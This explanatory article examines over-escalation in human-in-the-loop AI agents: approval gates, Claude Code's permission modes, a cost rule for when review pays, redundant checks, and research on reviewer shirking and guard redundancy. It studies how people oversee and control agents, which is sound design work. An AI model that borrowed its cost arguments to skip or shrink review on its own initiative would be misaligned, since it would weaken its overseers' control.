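# Over-escalation in human-in-the-loop AI systems: redundant gates, reversible low-stakes actions and noisy triggers

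## What an approval gate is and when review becomes excessive

An approval gate is a point where an AI system stops and waits for a person to allow or forbid its next action. Engineers call a system with such gates "human-in-the-loop". Gates are a standard safety measure for agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools instead of only answering in text. They let a person catch a harmful action before it happens, but they also take up that person's time and delay the work. For some gates, these drawbacks outweigh the benefit, and this excessive review is called over-escalation.

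Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call that specifies the tool and its inputs, and the program around the model carries out the call. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix an error in how an online shop calculates shipping charges. The agent finds the faulty line and asks permission to edit the file, then to run the shop's automated tests. When the tests pass, it asks permission to deploy the new version to production, the live site where customers pay. The developer approves each request in turn, the third about as quickly as the first two.

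The prompts look similar on screen, but the actions carry different risks. A bad edit is easy to undo because version control keeps every earlier state of a file, and the tests run on the developer's own machine without affecting the shop. A bad deployment, however, overcharges real customers until somebody notices.

In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops for the developer's approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Each of these stops is a gate. The rule that caused the stop is the trigger, the developer is the reviewer, and escalation is the system handing the decision to the reviewer.

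### The parts of a gate

When an agent proposes a tool call, the program compares it with the gate's trigger. In Claude Code, this comparison happens outside the model. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes deny, ask and allow rules, which the program checks in that order, applying the first match. A developer can also tell the agent in the prompt to leave the payment code alone, and the model may well comply, but only a rule in the program enforces the restriction.

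Triggers vary considerably between products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined the approval mechanisms of existing agents and found that some triggers fire on every action, while others fire only on commands that match a list of dangerous patterns. Others fire when the estimated risk is high or when the agent tries to reach beyond a confined area of the computer. Microsoft's Agent Framework also supports a trigger that fires when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold.

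Once the trigger fires, the action waits. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as an interruption that routes the decision to a higher authority and resumes execution only when that authority responds. Under this definition, the authority can be another agent or an automated workflow, but at an approval gate it is a person. A gate holds the action until that person responds, whereas a notification that version 12 is live reaches the reviewer after the deployment.

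Approval requests often don't give the reviewer much information. Wang and colleagues found that some products displayed little beyond a request to allow the action, while Claude Code displayed the raw command or, for a file edit, the changed lines. Products usually showed a bare command on a single line, which a technical user can judge but most other people cannot. Reviewers also read selectively. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Among those who answered the questions about permission requests, 31.8% reported checking which file a request named, and 25.2% concentrated on the command or the title.

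Finally, the person approves or rejects the action. The most common design also lets them save an approval, so that the same action no longer needs review. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the reviewer change the inputs of a call before approving it. The action then runs, or the agent receives a rejection and has to stop or try something else.

### Other ways of overseeing an agent

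*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) bases its scale of autonomy on five roles, of which approving actions is only one: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them at Microsoft, and found that they set limits in advance, planned jointly with the agent, monitored it as it worked and reviewed its output. Developers can do all of this without stopping the agent before every action.

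Plan approval comes closest to a gate because the agent waits for the user's decision. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, and edits normally stay blocked until the user accepts it. The user therefore judges the whole approach before any of it is built. *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) relays figures from Anthropic showing that users approved 97% of individual permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. A developer may reject a plan because another design looks better, so the higher rejection rate is weak evidence that people review plans more carefully.

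Agents also stop to ask what the user wants. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when agents should check with the user, separates requests for permission from requests for a missing fact. An agent that finds two files named final_report.pdf and asks which one the user means needs a fact, which permission would not supply. An agent that asks whether it may permanently delete a file already has the facts and needs only authority. Many stops that look like requests for approval have another purpose. Anthropic examined 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops. When the agent stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches, at 35%. Getting approval or confirmation before an action accounted for 11%.

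An approval gate blocks an action until a reviewer approves it, while monitoring lets the action go ahead unless someone intervenes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said that they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, and 52.3% said that they check the result once the agent has finished. Checking afterwards protects against faults that someone can still repair.

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent's commands can reach. The operating system enforces these limits without any judgement about particular actions. Gates and sandboxes are often used together. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands inside its sandbox without asking, but asks for approval before a command goes outside it.

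### When a review costs more than it saves

Over-escalation means sending an action to a person for review when the expected harm the review prevents is smaller than the burden it adds. The harm prevented depends on how likely the action is to be wrong, how much damage it would do, and whether the reviewer would catch the fault. The burden includes the reviewer's time, the delay to the work, and the attention the reviewer no longer has for the next request.

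The number of prompts is a poor substitute for this comparison. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two guards, programs that decide which actions need a person's approval. One escalates five actions a day and the other five hundred, and Turan argues that the busier guard can be less safe because its reviewer tires. Yet heavy escalation can also be right. Turan assigned a penalty of 1 for escalating a safe action, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that the guard should have blocked. On 125 deliberately difficult agent actions, in a calculation that ignored reviewer fatigue, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. Turan chose those penalties, and a milder ratio would have changed the result. Infrequent prompts can also be excessive. An agent that stops once a week to confirm the font of an internal memo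 over-escalates if nobody would mind the wrong font.

One could instead define excessive review by what people think an agent should do. Pochampally counts a model as over-intervening when it holds back but most of the human annotators would have gone ahead. That standard is simple to apply, but the three annotators often disagreed, splitting two to one on 70 of the 149 scenarios where they reached a majority. Weighing the expected harm of a fault against the burden of review will not make people agree either, but it lets them find out whether they differ over the odds of a fault, the damage it would do or the burden of an interruption.

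Approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as similar requests accumulate, is an effect of over-escalation. A single pointless stop is still over-escalation, even if it tires nobody. A high approval rate doesn't settle whether a gate is excessive. The 97% rate that Vonk relays could come from reviewers who read everything and found little wrong, or equally from reviewers who read nothing. Even if they read everything, the value of the gate depends on what the other 3% of actions would have done.

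A model that refuses a task as harmful is not escalating, because the user has no pending action to approve. Under-escalation, the opposite of over-escalation, occurs when an action runs without a review that would have been worth the effort. The same system can make both errors if its trigger fires on every test run but misses a deployment script with a harmless-looking name.

Over-escalation takes three main forms. At a redundant gate, a person looks for faults that a deterministic check (ordinary code that gives the same result for the same input) has already ruled out. For example, a reviewer might confirm by eye that a payment is under the spending cap after the program has compared the two numbers. A gate on a reversible, low-stakes action delays work that the user could easily undo, such as moving a generated thumbnail to the Trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days in Pochampally's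 example. A noisy trigger fires mostly on harmless actions, so the reviewer spends most of the time dismissing false alarms.

### Where people review agents today

Most agent products have gates. Wang and colleagues examined 21 widely used systems as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin, and found that 15 had runtime approval, their term for a gate. Sixteen let users limit what the agent can reach, and 14 let them write rules for its behaviour, so most of the systems must combine at least two of these mechanisms. The study used public documents to count which products offer each mechanism, so it doesn't show how often users encounter them. It also found no product that automatically checked actions against the user's stated task, but this is doubtful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a setting in which a second model, a classifier,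 reviews actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, it blocks those that go beyond the user's request.

Anthropic's February 2026 study used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which other firms' software uses Claude. Claude scored the risk of each call from 1, for no consequences if something goes wrong, to 10, for possible substantial harm. It used general judgement rather than fixed criteria for each level, so the scores are more useful for comparing actions than on their own. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. The great majority were at the low end. Deploying bug fixes to production web applications averaged 3.6, and sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7. The riskiest group that Anthropic listed, disguised backdoors for stealing access keys, averaged 6.0, and the company expects that many of the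 riskiest groups were security evaluations.

A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, while only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Even if a person was involved in every irreversible call, those calls would be only about 1% of the calls with human involvement. This doesn't show that the other 99% were over-escalated, because involvement includes giving instructions as well as approving actions. The 73% is also an upper bound, since in Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person but sometimes found one who was not there. A reversible action may still do damage before anyone thinks to reverse it.

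Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the least complex tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. The gap is consistent with people reviewing what is easy to review, but it does not establish that they review the wrong calls, because more complex tasks are not necessarily more dangerous.

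In Claude Code, where Anthropic could observe whole sessions, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but manual approval was the default at the time, and experienced users may bring harder tasks that need more correction. The figures also don't measure how often either group let a harmful action through, so they only partly support Anthropic's advice to policymakers that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic also sells the product and has an interest in fewer interruptions.

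The data come from one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and software engineering made up nearly half of the API calls. Anthropic saw each call in isolation and could not tell what it led to or whether a customer's staff later reviewed the result. Sampling by call also gives extra weight to agents that make many small calls, such as repeated file edits.

Vonk reports that new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began opening in auto mode on 14 August 2026, with the classifier reviewing actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code from version 2.1.283 onward. In auto mode, a developer fixing the shipping charges would see no routine prompt for the edit or the test run, but the classifier would by default block the deployment to production.

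## Weighing a trigger against the consequences of acting unreviewed

A team can decide whether a gate is worth having by comparing the expected cost of letting a set of actions run with the expected cost of holding each one until a person has looked at it. The policy with the lower expected cost is better. "Expected" means averaged over many similar actions, so a 1% chance of losing $500 counts as $5.

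### Deriving the rule

The comparison uses six quantities. Once the trigger has fired, p is the chance that the action is wrong, and L is the loss if a wrong action runs. The review itself causes a loss c, which includes the reviewer's time and the delay in waiting for an answer. The reviewer stops a wrong action with probability s, the catch rate, and blocks a right action with probability f. G is the loss from each right action blocked.

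If the action runs unreviewed, a right action costs nothing and a wrong one costs L, so the expected cost is p·L.

If a person reviews it first, the team pays c every time. The reviewer misses a wrong action with probability 1 − s, so the team still loses L in a share p·(1 − s) of cases. In a further share (1 − p)·f, the reviewer blocks a right action and the team loses G. The expected cost of the gate is therefore:

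c + p·(1 − s)·L + (1 − p)·f·G

The gate pays when this total is smaller than p·L. Subtracting p·(1 − s)·L from both sides leaves the rule:

p·s·L > c + (1 − p)·f·G

The left side is the loss that the review prevents. The right side is the loss from doing the review plus the loss from the reviewer's wrong refusals.

A hypothetical online shop uses an AI agent to issue refunds. (Figures here and in later examples are made up unless a source is named.) In one month the trigger fires on 1,000 refunds, of which 20 are wrong, and each wrong refund loses the shop $200. Without a gate, the shop loses $4,000. Reviewing all 1,000 refunds costs $2 each, or $2,000. A reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong refunds misses four, which costs another $800. If the same reviewer blocks 5% of the 980 right refunds, 49 customers complain, at a cost of $10 each. The total is $3,290, so the gate saves the shop $710.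 If the reviewer blocked 15% of the right refunds, the total would be $4,270, and the shop would lose less without the gate.

L is how much worse it is to let a wrong action run than to stop it, and G is how much worse it is to block a right action than to let it run. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which covers classifiers whose mistakes have unequal costs, Elkan (2001) warns that people easily write down contradictory costs by measuring them from different starting points. Counting a cost twice is a similar danger, so a shop that includes the customer's irritation at a slow refund in c should not include it again in G.

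### The threshold for a perfect reviewer

If the reviewer catches every wrong action and never blocks a right one, then s = 1 and f = 0. The rule becomes p·L > c, or p > c/L. An agent's confidence is its estimate of the chance that it is right, which is 1 − p if the estimate is accurate. The agent should therefore escalate when its confidence is below 1 − c/L.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) proved in *Act or Escalate?* that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. In their model, an AI system predicts what a person would decide, then either acts on the prediction or hands the decision to the person. Handing it over has a fixed labour cost. Acting costs nothing if the prediction is right and a larger fixed amount if it is wrong. The threshold is 75% when a mistake costs four times as much as a review, and 98% when it costs fifty times as much.

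The proof compares the expected loss from escalating with the expected loss from acting at each level of confidence. The loss from escalating is always c, while the expected loss from acting falls steadily as confidence rises. The two are equal when confidence is 1 − c/L, so escalating has the lower expected loss below that point and acting has the lower expected loss above it.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the right answer as whatever the person prefers, so the person in this model cannot be wrong. That is reasonable when the system is guessing which of two films someone would rate higher. It fits a software deployment less well, since a developer can approve a broken version and later regret it.

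Their second theorem covers confidence that is consistently too high or too low. Suppose the right threshold is 75%, but the model overstates its confidence by ten percentage points. It will act on decisions it has only a 65% chance of getting right, where the expected loss is 1.4 times the cost of a review. A model that understates its confidence by the same amount over-escalates. It sends for review decisions it would get right 84% of the time, where the expected loss is only 0.64 times the cost of a review. Expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction. All the extra cost comes from actions whose true chance of being correct lies between the right threshold and the shifted one, so a bias does little harm if few actions fall in that range.

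The core of this reasoning is much older than AI agents. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can decline to answer. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises Chow's model, the system should abstain when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from abstaining. Decision analysts of the 1960s had also worked out that information is worth the improvement it brings to the expected result of a decision. A review provides information about one action, and even perfect information can save no more than p·L. If c is greater than p·L, no amount of reviewer training will make the gate worthwhile.

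Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied expected values to LookOut, a program that could ask before acting. LookOut read a Microsoft Outlook user's email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking. An unwanted question is usually less annoying than an unwanted appointment, but asking slows down a user who does want the appointment. Asking was therefore best only when the probability fell between two thresholds.

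An approval gate has the same two thresholds. An agent that is 95% sure its action is wrong should usually try something else instead of asking for permission. Horvitz also noted that the thresholds change with the user's situation. An unwanted appointment window is more disruptive to someone concentrating on other work, so the program should require a higher probability that the user wants one before opening it. For a gate, c also depends on when the request arrives. A request that takes one minute to read may still hold up the agent until the next morning if it arrives at six in the evening.

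### When the reviewer can be wrong

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a threshold for handing a task to a helper that makes mistakes. A small "junior" AI model works through the task in steps and can hand it over to a larger "senior" model, which answers correctly with probability q. The handover carries a penalty γ, which covers the senior's computing and the added delay. Each further step by the junior carries a penalty κ, and T − t steps remain. A wrong final answer from either model carries a penalty L.

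Handing over therefore has an expected cost of γ + (1 − q)·L. If the junior has a probability b of succeeding, finishing the task alone has an expected cost of (T − t)·κ + (1 − b)·L. Handing over is cheaper when:

b < q − γ/L + (T − t)·κ/L

A more reliable senior raises the threshold through q, so the junior hands over more often. A larger penalty for handing over lowers the threshold through γ/L, although this matters less when mistakes are more serious. The last term raises the threshold because an early handover spares the junior the remaining work.

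At the junior's final step, no work remains, so the threshold is q − γ/L. If the senior is perfect, q = 1 and this is the threshold that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved. In Shaikh's simulation, the senior was right 90% of the time and the penalty for a handover was 15% of the penalty for a wrong answer, so the final threshold was 75%. With a perfect senior and the same penalties, it would have been 85%.

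Shaikh's final threshold is also a special case of the general rule. The senior works out its own answer, so it corrects a wrong answer with probability s = q and spoils a right one with probability f = 1 − q. A spoiled answer causes the same loss as any other wrong answer, so G = L. A junior with a 95% chance of success at its last step should therefore never hand over to a senior that is right 90% of the time, however large the loss from a mistake.

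This conclusion doesn't carry over to most approval gates, where the reviewer can stop an action but does not replace it. Wrongly blocking a change to a customer database might delay it by a day, while wrongly approving it might lose the data. Review becomes more worthwhile as L grows if G stays the same.

Shaikh assumes that the senior is equally reliable on easy and difficult queries, and acknowledges that this makes the simulated results look better than they should. The same assumption would overstate a human reviewer's reliability, because the mistakes that get past an agent are often hard for a person to see too. A team that measures s by planting obvious errors will therefore probably overestimate it.

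The formula also leaves out the option of working a little longer before deciding, which led to over-escalation in the simulation. The junior began with a 60% chance of success, below the first-step threshold of 82.8%, and it handed over 62% of queries after producing a single token (a word or part of one). It handed over 68% in total, and 93.4% of the final answers were correct. A policy that accounted for the value of waiting for more evidence handed over only 40%, got 96.0% right and cost less. Shaikh built the simulation to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so a real system might show a smaller gap. Still, the result is a good reason not to ask for help at the first sign of doubt when the next step takes little work and would settle the question.

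### Three actions compared

A hypothetical software team pays $1 per review, for about one minute of work at $60 an hour. The reviewer catches half of all wrong actions (s = 0.5) and never blocks a right one (f = 0). The agent edits files under version control, emails customers, and runs migrations, which change the structure of the production database.

| Action | Chance it is wrong (p) | Loss if wrong (L) | Loss prevented per review (p·s·L) | Break-even loss |
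|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a version-controlled file | 5% | $2 | $0.05 | $40 |
| Email to a customer | 3% | $100 | $1.50 | $67 |
| Production migration | 1% | $50,000 | $250 | $200 |

The file edit is the least worth reviewing of the three actions, even though it is the most likely to be wrong. Its review costs the team $1 and prevents five cents of loss, and even a perfect reviewer would prevent only ten cents. The migration is the least likely to be wrong, but its review is worth 250 times what it costs.

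The last column gives the break-even loss, at which a review pays for itself. With f = 0, p·s·L equals c when the loss is c/(p·s). A bad edit would have to cost $40, twenty times the estimate, before the team had reason to review edits.

The email is the close case, and whether it should be reviewed depends on the reviewer's catch rate, s. The review is worth its $1 cost only if s is above one third. If too many other requests tire the reviewer and s falls to 0.14, reviewing the email prevents only $0.42 of loss. The migration review would still be worth $70 at that rate.

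The cost of review has to be compared with the loss it prevents separately for each kind of action, because a gate on everything can look worthwhile even when most of its stops are not. If the agent makes 100 edits, sends ten emails and runs one migration in a day, reviewing all of them costs $111 and prevents $270 of expected loss. Reviewing only the emails and the migration costs $11 and still prevents $265. The 100 edit reviews therefore cost $100 and prevent only $5 of expected loss.

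An average loss can also come mostly from rare, expensive errors. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 wrong emails contain a typing error that costs $1, and the other one exposes a customer's private data at a cost of $10,000. The average loss is about $101, close to the figure in the table, but nearly all of it comes from the leak. A reviewer who spots every typing error and misses every leak catches 99% of wrong emails but prevents only about 1% of the loss. A reviewer who lets typing errors through but always checks the recipient and the attachment would be far more valuable. The catch rate in the rule should therefore weight each fault by its cost.

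Losses also vary within a single kind of action. Elkan describes a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card purchase. Refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, but a $1,000 purchase at just under 4%. As Elkan points out, it can make sense to refuse a large purchase that is probably legitimate. By the same reasoning, an agent's email to one customer about opening hours and its email to 5,000 customers about a price rise should have different values of L.

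### Rules that join conditions with "or"

Many agents are designed to escalate if any one of several conditions holds, rather than by multiplying probability by loss. In Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent escalates if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or it is over budget. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes governing agents with a system modelled on human self-control. Its agent escalates if a rule prohibits the action outright, if the action is irreversible, or if the agent is unsure whether the action is permissible. A person must confirm an irreversible action in this system even when it appears to comply with every rule.

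Such rules are easy to write and audit, but each condition ignores the others. For example, an agent that follows Roitman's rule with a confidence threshold of 90% may be only 60% sure which of two folders the user wants for a temporary file. A wrong guess would waste 50 cents of somebody's time, so the expected loss is 20 cents, but the agent stops to ask. It stops again before posting "build finished" in the team's chat because it can't undo the message once people have read it, although there is only a 1% chance of a mix-up that would cost $1. It stops a third time because a five-cent web search would take the task over its $20 budget. The team pays $1 for each of the three reviews, and even a perfect reviewer could prevent at most 26 cents of expected loss in total.

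The same rule can also let an expensive mistake through. Suppose the agent updates a shop's price list overnight and is 95% confident that the new prices are right. Anyone can restore the old list, and the update is free, so none of the rule's three conditions is met. But if wrong prices would cost the shop $1,000 by morning, the expected loss is $50. A $1 review that catches half of such errors would reduce that expected loss by $25.

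Changing "or" to "and" would only replace one error with another. The production migration in the table would run without review because the agent is 99% confident, even though its review is the most valuable of the three.

Multiplying the probability that the agent is wrong (p) by the loss a mistake would cause (L) prevents either from deciding the matter alone. If a review costs $1 and catches half of all mistakes, it breaks even when p·L equals $2. An agent that is 40% likely to be wrong should therefore ask for review only if a mistake would cost more than $5, while one that is 1% likely to be wrong should ask only if it would cost more than $200.

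A confidence threshold implies an assumption about costs, even if no one has written it down. Horvitz noted that when designers or users set a threshold directly, they imply values for the possible outcomes. With a perfect reviewer, a 90% threshold is correct only if a mistake costs ten times as much as a review. If a review costs $1, a team that applies this threshold to every action is treating a $2 file edit and a $50,000 migration as if each could lose $10.

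The main argument for an "or" rule is that it still works when the agent's confidence is badly wrong. An agent that is mistakenly certain about a migration would stop anyway, because the irreversibility condition doesn't depend on its confidence. This is a sound reason to require review before irreversible actions that could cause large losses, but not before sending a chat message.

A team can keep most of the simplicity of fixed conditions by sorting actions into a few bands by potential loss and giving each band its own review threshold. With the same $1 review and a catch rate of one half, actions that could lose $2 need no review, and actions that could lose $100 need review when the chance of error is above 2%. For actions that could lose $50,000, the threshold is 0.004%, which in practice means reviewing all of them.

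### When the odds and losses are unknown

Teams rarely know p or L precisely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list the assumption of known, fixed costs as a limitation of their work. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, Elkan (2001) describes work with Bianca Zadrozny on problems where both costs and probabilities differ from case to case and must be estimated from data.

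Deciding on a gate usually takes much less precision than this, because the team only has to know whether an action falls above or below the break-even point. For the file edits, it can ask whether a bad edit typically costs more than $40. Most developers could answer that even if they couldn't say whether the true figure is $1 or $5.

If even this is uncertain, the team can try a low and a high value for each quantity. Suppose that reviewers catch half of all errors, that edits are wrong between 1% and 10% of the time, and that a bad edit costs between 50 cents and $10. A review then prevents at most 50 cents of loss on average, which is less than it costs, so the gate isn't justified even on the most pessimistic figures. Now suppose that migrations are wrong between 0.1% and 5% of the time and that a bad one costs between $5,000 and $500,000. A review then prevents at least $2.50 of loss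 on average, which is more than it costs, so the gate is justified even on the most optimistic figures.

They do not settle whether to review the email. If p lies between 1% and 6% and L between $20 and $300, a review prevents between 10 cents and $9 of loss, and the $1 cost of a review falls inside that range. To narrow the range, the team could check 300 sent emails after the fact. If nine were wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between about 1.4% and 5.6%. That still leaves room for doubt, but the team could also work out what the nine mistakes cost, which would probably improve its estimate of L more than any discussion could.

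Rare actions are harder to learn about in this way. Even with a failure rate of nearly 14%, twenty migrations in a row would run without a fault about one time in twenty. For rare actions, the decision therefore has to rest mostly on L.

Shaikh shows that if the junior model uses the break-even threshold, errors in its estimated chance of success raise the expected cost by at most L times the average error. Estimates that are off by two percentage points on average add at most $2 per decision when $100 is at stake, and at most $1,000 when $50,000 is at stake. The actual increase is usually smaller, because an error adds no cost unless it moves the estimate across the threshold. An agent's confidence estimates can therefore be accurate enough for decisions where mistakes are cheap but not for those where mistakes are expensive.

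Ranges don't help when nobody can put an upper limit on the loss, so a gate on such an action needs a different justification. The next sections each examine one quantity in the rule, starting with p when code has already checked the action.

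## Gates that repeat what code has already checked

A gate merely repeats a deterministic check when the reviewer looks only for what the check has already tested, wherever the gate sits in the workflow. If two people review the same action right after the same automated check, it can be that only one review is useful, because the reviewers look for different things.

Suppose an agent copies customers' details from letters into an insurer's database, and a validator rejects any record that doesn't fit a schema of required fields and value types. A reviewer who then confirms that the date of birth is a date will never find a fault, because the validator has already rejected any record without one. The reviewer might find a fault by comparing the date with the customer's letter, since a wrong date still fits the schema.

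A payment service may likewise refuse any transfer above $500. A reviewer who confirms that $480 is less than $500 repeats the service's check, while one who remembers that the supplier received the same $480 last week is considering something the cap doesn't cover. Ten transfers of $480 in one afternoon would also pass, because the cap limits each transfer but not their total.

Software teams often protect the branch they use to build the production version, so the server rejects any direct push (an upload of changes) to it. Asking a developer to confirm that a push is going to a different branch is therefore redundant, because the server would reject a push to the protected branch anyway. Branch protection does not test whether the pushed code works.

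When code fully checks a property, a person who reviews the same property catches nothing more. In the cost rule, p is then zero for that fault, so the review prevents no loss, however skilled the reviewer and however large L is. This only holds if the code tests the same action that later runs and the agent can't bypass the check. An agent that also had the company's bank login could make a transfer without going through the payment service. Somebody also has to set the cap correctly, but a person can check that when the cap changes instead of at every payment.

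### What a reviewer adds to an imperfect check

Most checks miss some of the faults they are meant to find. Let k be the catch rate of the automated check. Out of all the actions that the agent proposes, a share p is wrong, and the check stops a share k of those, so a share p·(1 − k) gets through. If the reviewer catches a share s′ of the wrong actions that the check missed, and each would have cost L, the loss that the review prevents per proposed action is:

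p·(1 − k)·s′·L

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposed actions are wrong, an automated check stops 95 of them, and a human reviewer catches one of the remaining five. If the check passes every right action, the reviewer has to read 905 requests to make that one catch. At $1 per review, the gate is worth having only if a wrong action would lose more than $905. Without the automated check, the reviewer would read all 1,000 requests. If the reviewer caught half of the 100 wrong actions, the gate would be worth having if a wrong action would lose more than $20.

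The number of actions a reviewer rejects can overstate what the gate adds. If the same person reviewed all 1,000 actions before the check ran, they might stop 50 wrong ones, but the code would have stopped 49 of those anyway. To measure what a gate adds, a team should therefore count only the rejected actions that would have passed the check.

In this example, the reviewer catches 50% of wrong actions in general but only 20% of those that the check missed. Reviewers are likely to do worse on these because faults that escape a good check are often hard for people to spot too. The reviewer and the check may also rely on the same bad information. If a support ticket gives the wrong customer number, an action that uses that number will match the ticket whether code or a reviewer compares them.

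The green tick that marks a passed test also encourages the reviewer to agree. The tick is good evidence, since only five of the 905 actions that reach the reviewer are wrong, about 0.6% compared with 10% at the start. Reading less closely is reasonable at those odds, but it lowers s′ further. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) divides related failures into those that share an external cause and those in which one failure causes another. The wrong customer number belongs to the first type, and a reviewer who stops reading because of a mistaken tick is close to the second.

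Evidence from code review fits this account but doesn't prove it. Rahman and Roy's *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018) found that whether anyone reviewed a change depended on the result of its automated build, and suggested that a pass gives reviewers more confidence. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) cites research on 685 GitHub projects where automated building and testing reduced review comments by about one per pull request (a proposed code change). The missing comment could have been about a fault that the automated checks had already found, which would be a real saving, or about one that nobody looked for.

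### Why a second guard may add little

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure.

Sagan's first concern was common-mode failure, in which one fault disables all the parts meant to back each other up. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's example of aircraft engines. An extra engine helps if the others stop, but it could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, a larger guard force is more likely to include an insider who helps the attackers. At an approval gate, three reviewers who all rely on the agent's own summary of its action can fail together if the summary is wrong.

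People may also shirk when they expect others to do the work. Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed after more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. The crash apparently happened because switches were installed upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, although a single crash can't show whether fewer would have done better.

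The remaining danger is overcompensation, or taking greater risks because a backup exists. Sagan explained the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. Managers stopped supporting a launch delay after an official reminded them that a second O-ring would seal the joint if the first failed, but the cold had weakened both. A software team could make the same mistake by writing fewer tests because a person approves every deployment.

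Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied in the same issue of *Risk Analysis* that the result depended on how strong these effects were. Sagan's model of shirking started with a single guard who was 75% effective, and each added guard lowered everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it reached zero with six guards. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each added guard multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead.

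Suppose one successful guard is enough and the guards succeed or fail independently. Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are then 84% effective and five are 56% effective. Under Bunn's, two are 87% effective and five are 92% effective, after which effectiveness slowly declines. Under either assumption, two guards are better than one, but less effective than the 94% they would reach if they didn't affect each other. Shirking on this scale would therefore make a second check less valuable, but not harmful.

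Bunn thought the multiplying version more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't expect effectiveness to collapse, but no public data could settle this. Extra guards could even make each guard more effective. Some guards at American power plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. Bunn proposed measuring the effect in exercises with mock attackers. A team can test a gate in a similar way by planting faulty actions that pass the automated checks and counting how many the reviewer stops.

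Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. In the basic model, officials hire guards until security seems to have reached the level they want, and this works. In the conference version of the paper, with insiders added and the ability to supervise guards fixed, security rises at first but falls before it reaches the target. Officials respond by hiring more guards, which makes infiltration more likely.

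The simulation supported two of the three mechanisms. Common-mode failure made the system backfire, while shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. Overcompensation left the system more exposed to a common-mode failure but did not backfire by itself. Because Ghaffarzadegan built the model from Sagan's hypotheses, it can show what follows from them but not how often real organisations behave this way. Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

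### Two people monitoring one automated system

Laboratory experiments measure shirking more directly. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) gave 36 participants, nearly all students, tasks modelled on those in a chemical plant's control room. One task was to monitor an automated system and check its diagnoses against the raw data. Some participants were solely responsible for this task, while others believed they shared it with a partner.

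Participants working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and those with a partner checked 85 each. Together, two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. If both had checked at the solo rate and chosen diagnoses independently, they would have covered about 137. The automation never failed during the experiment, so these figures measure checking effort, not faults caught.

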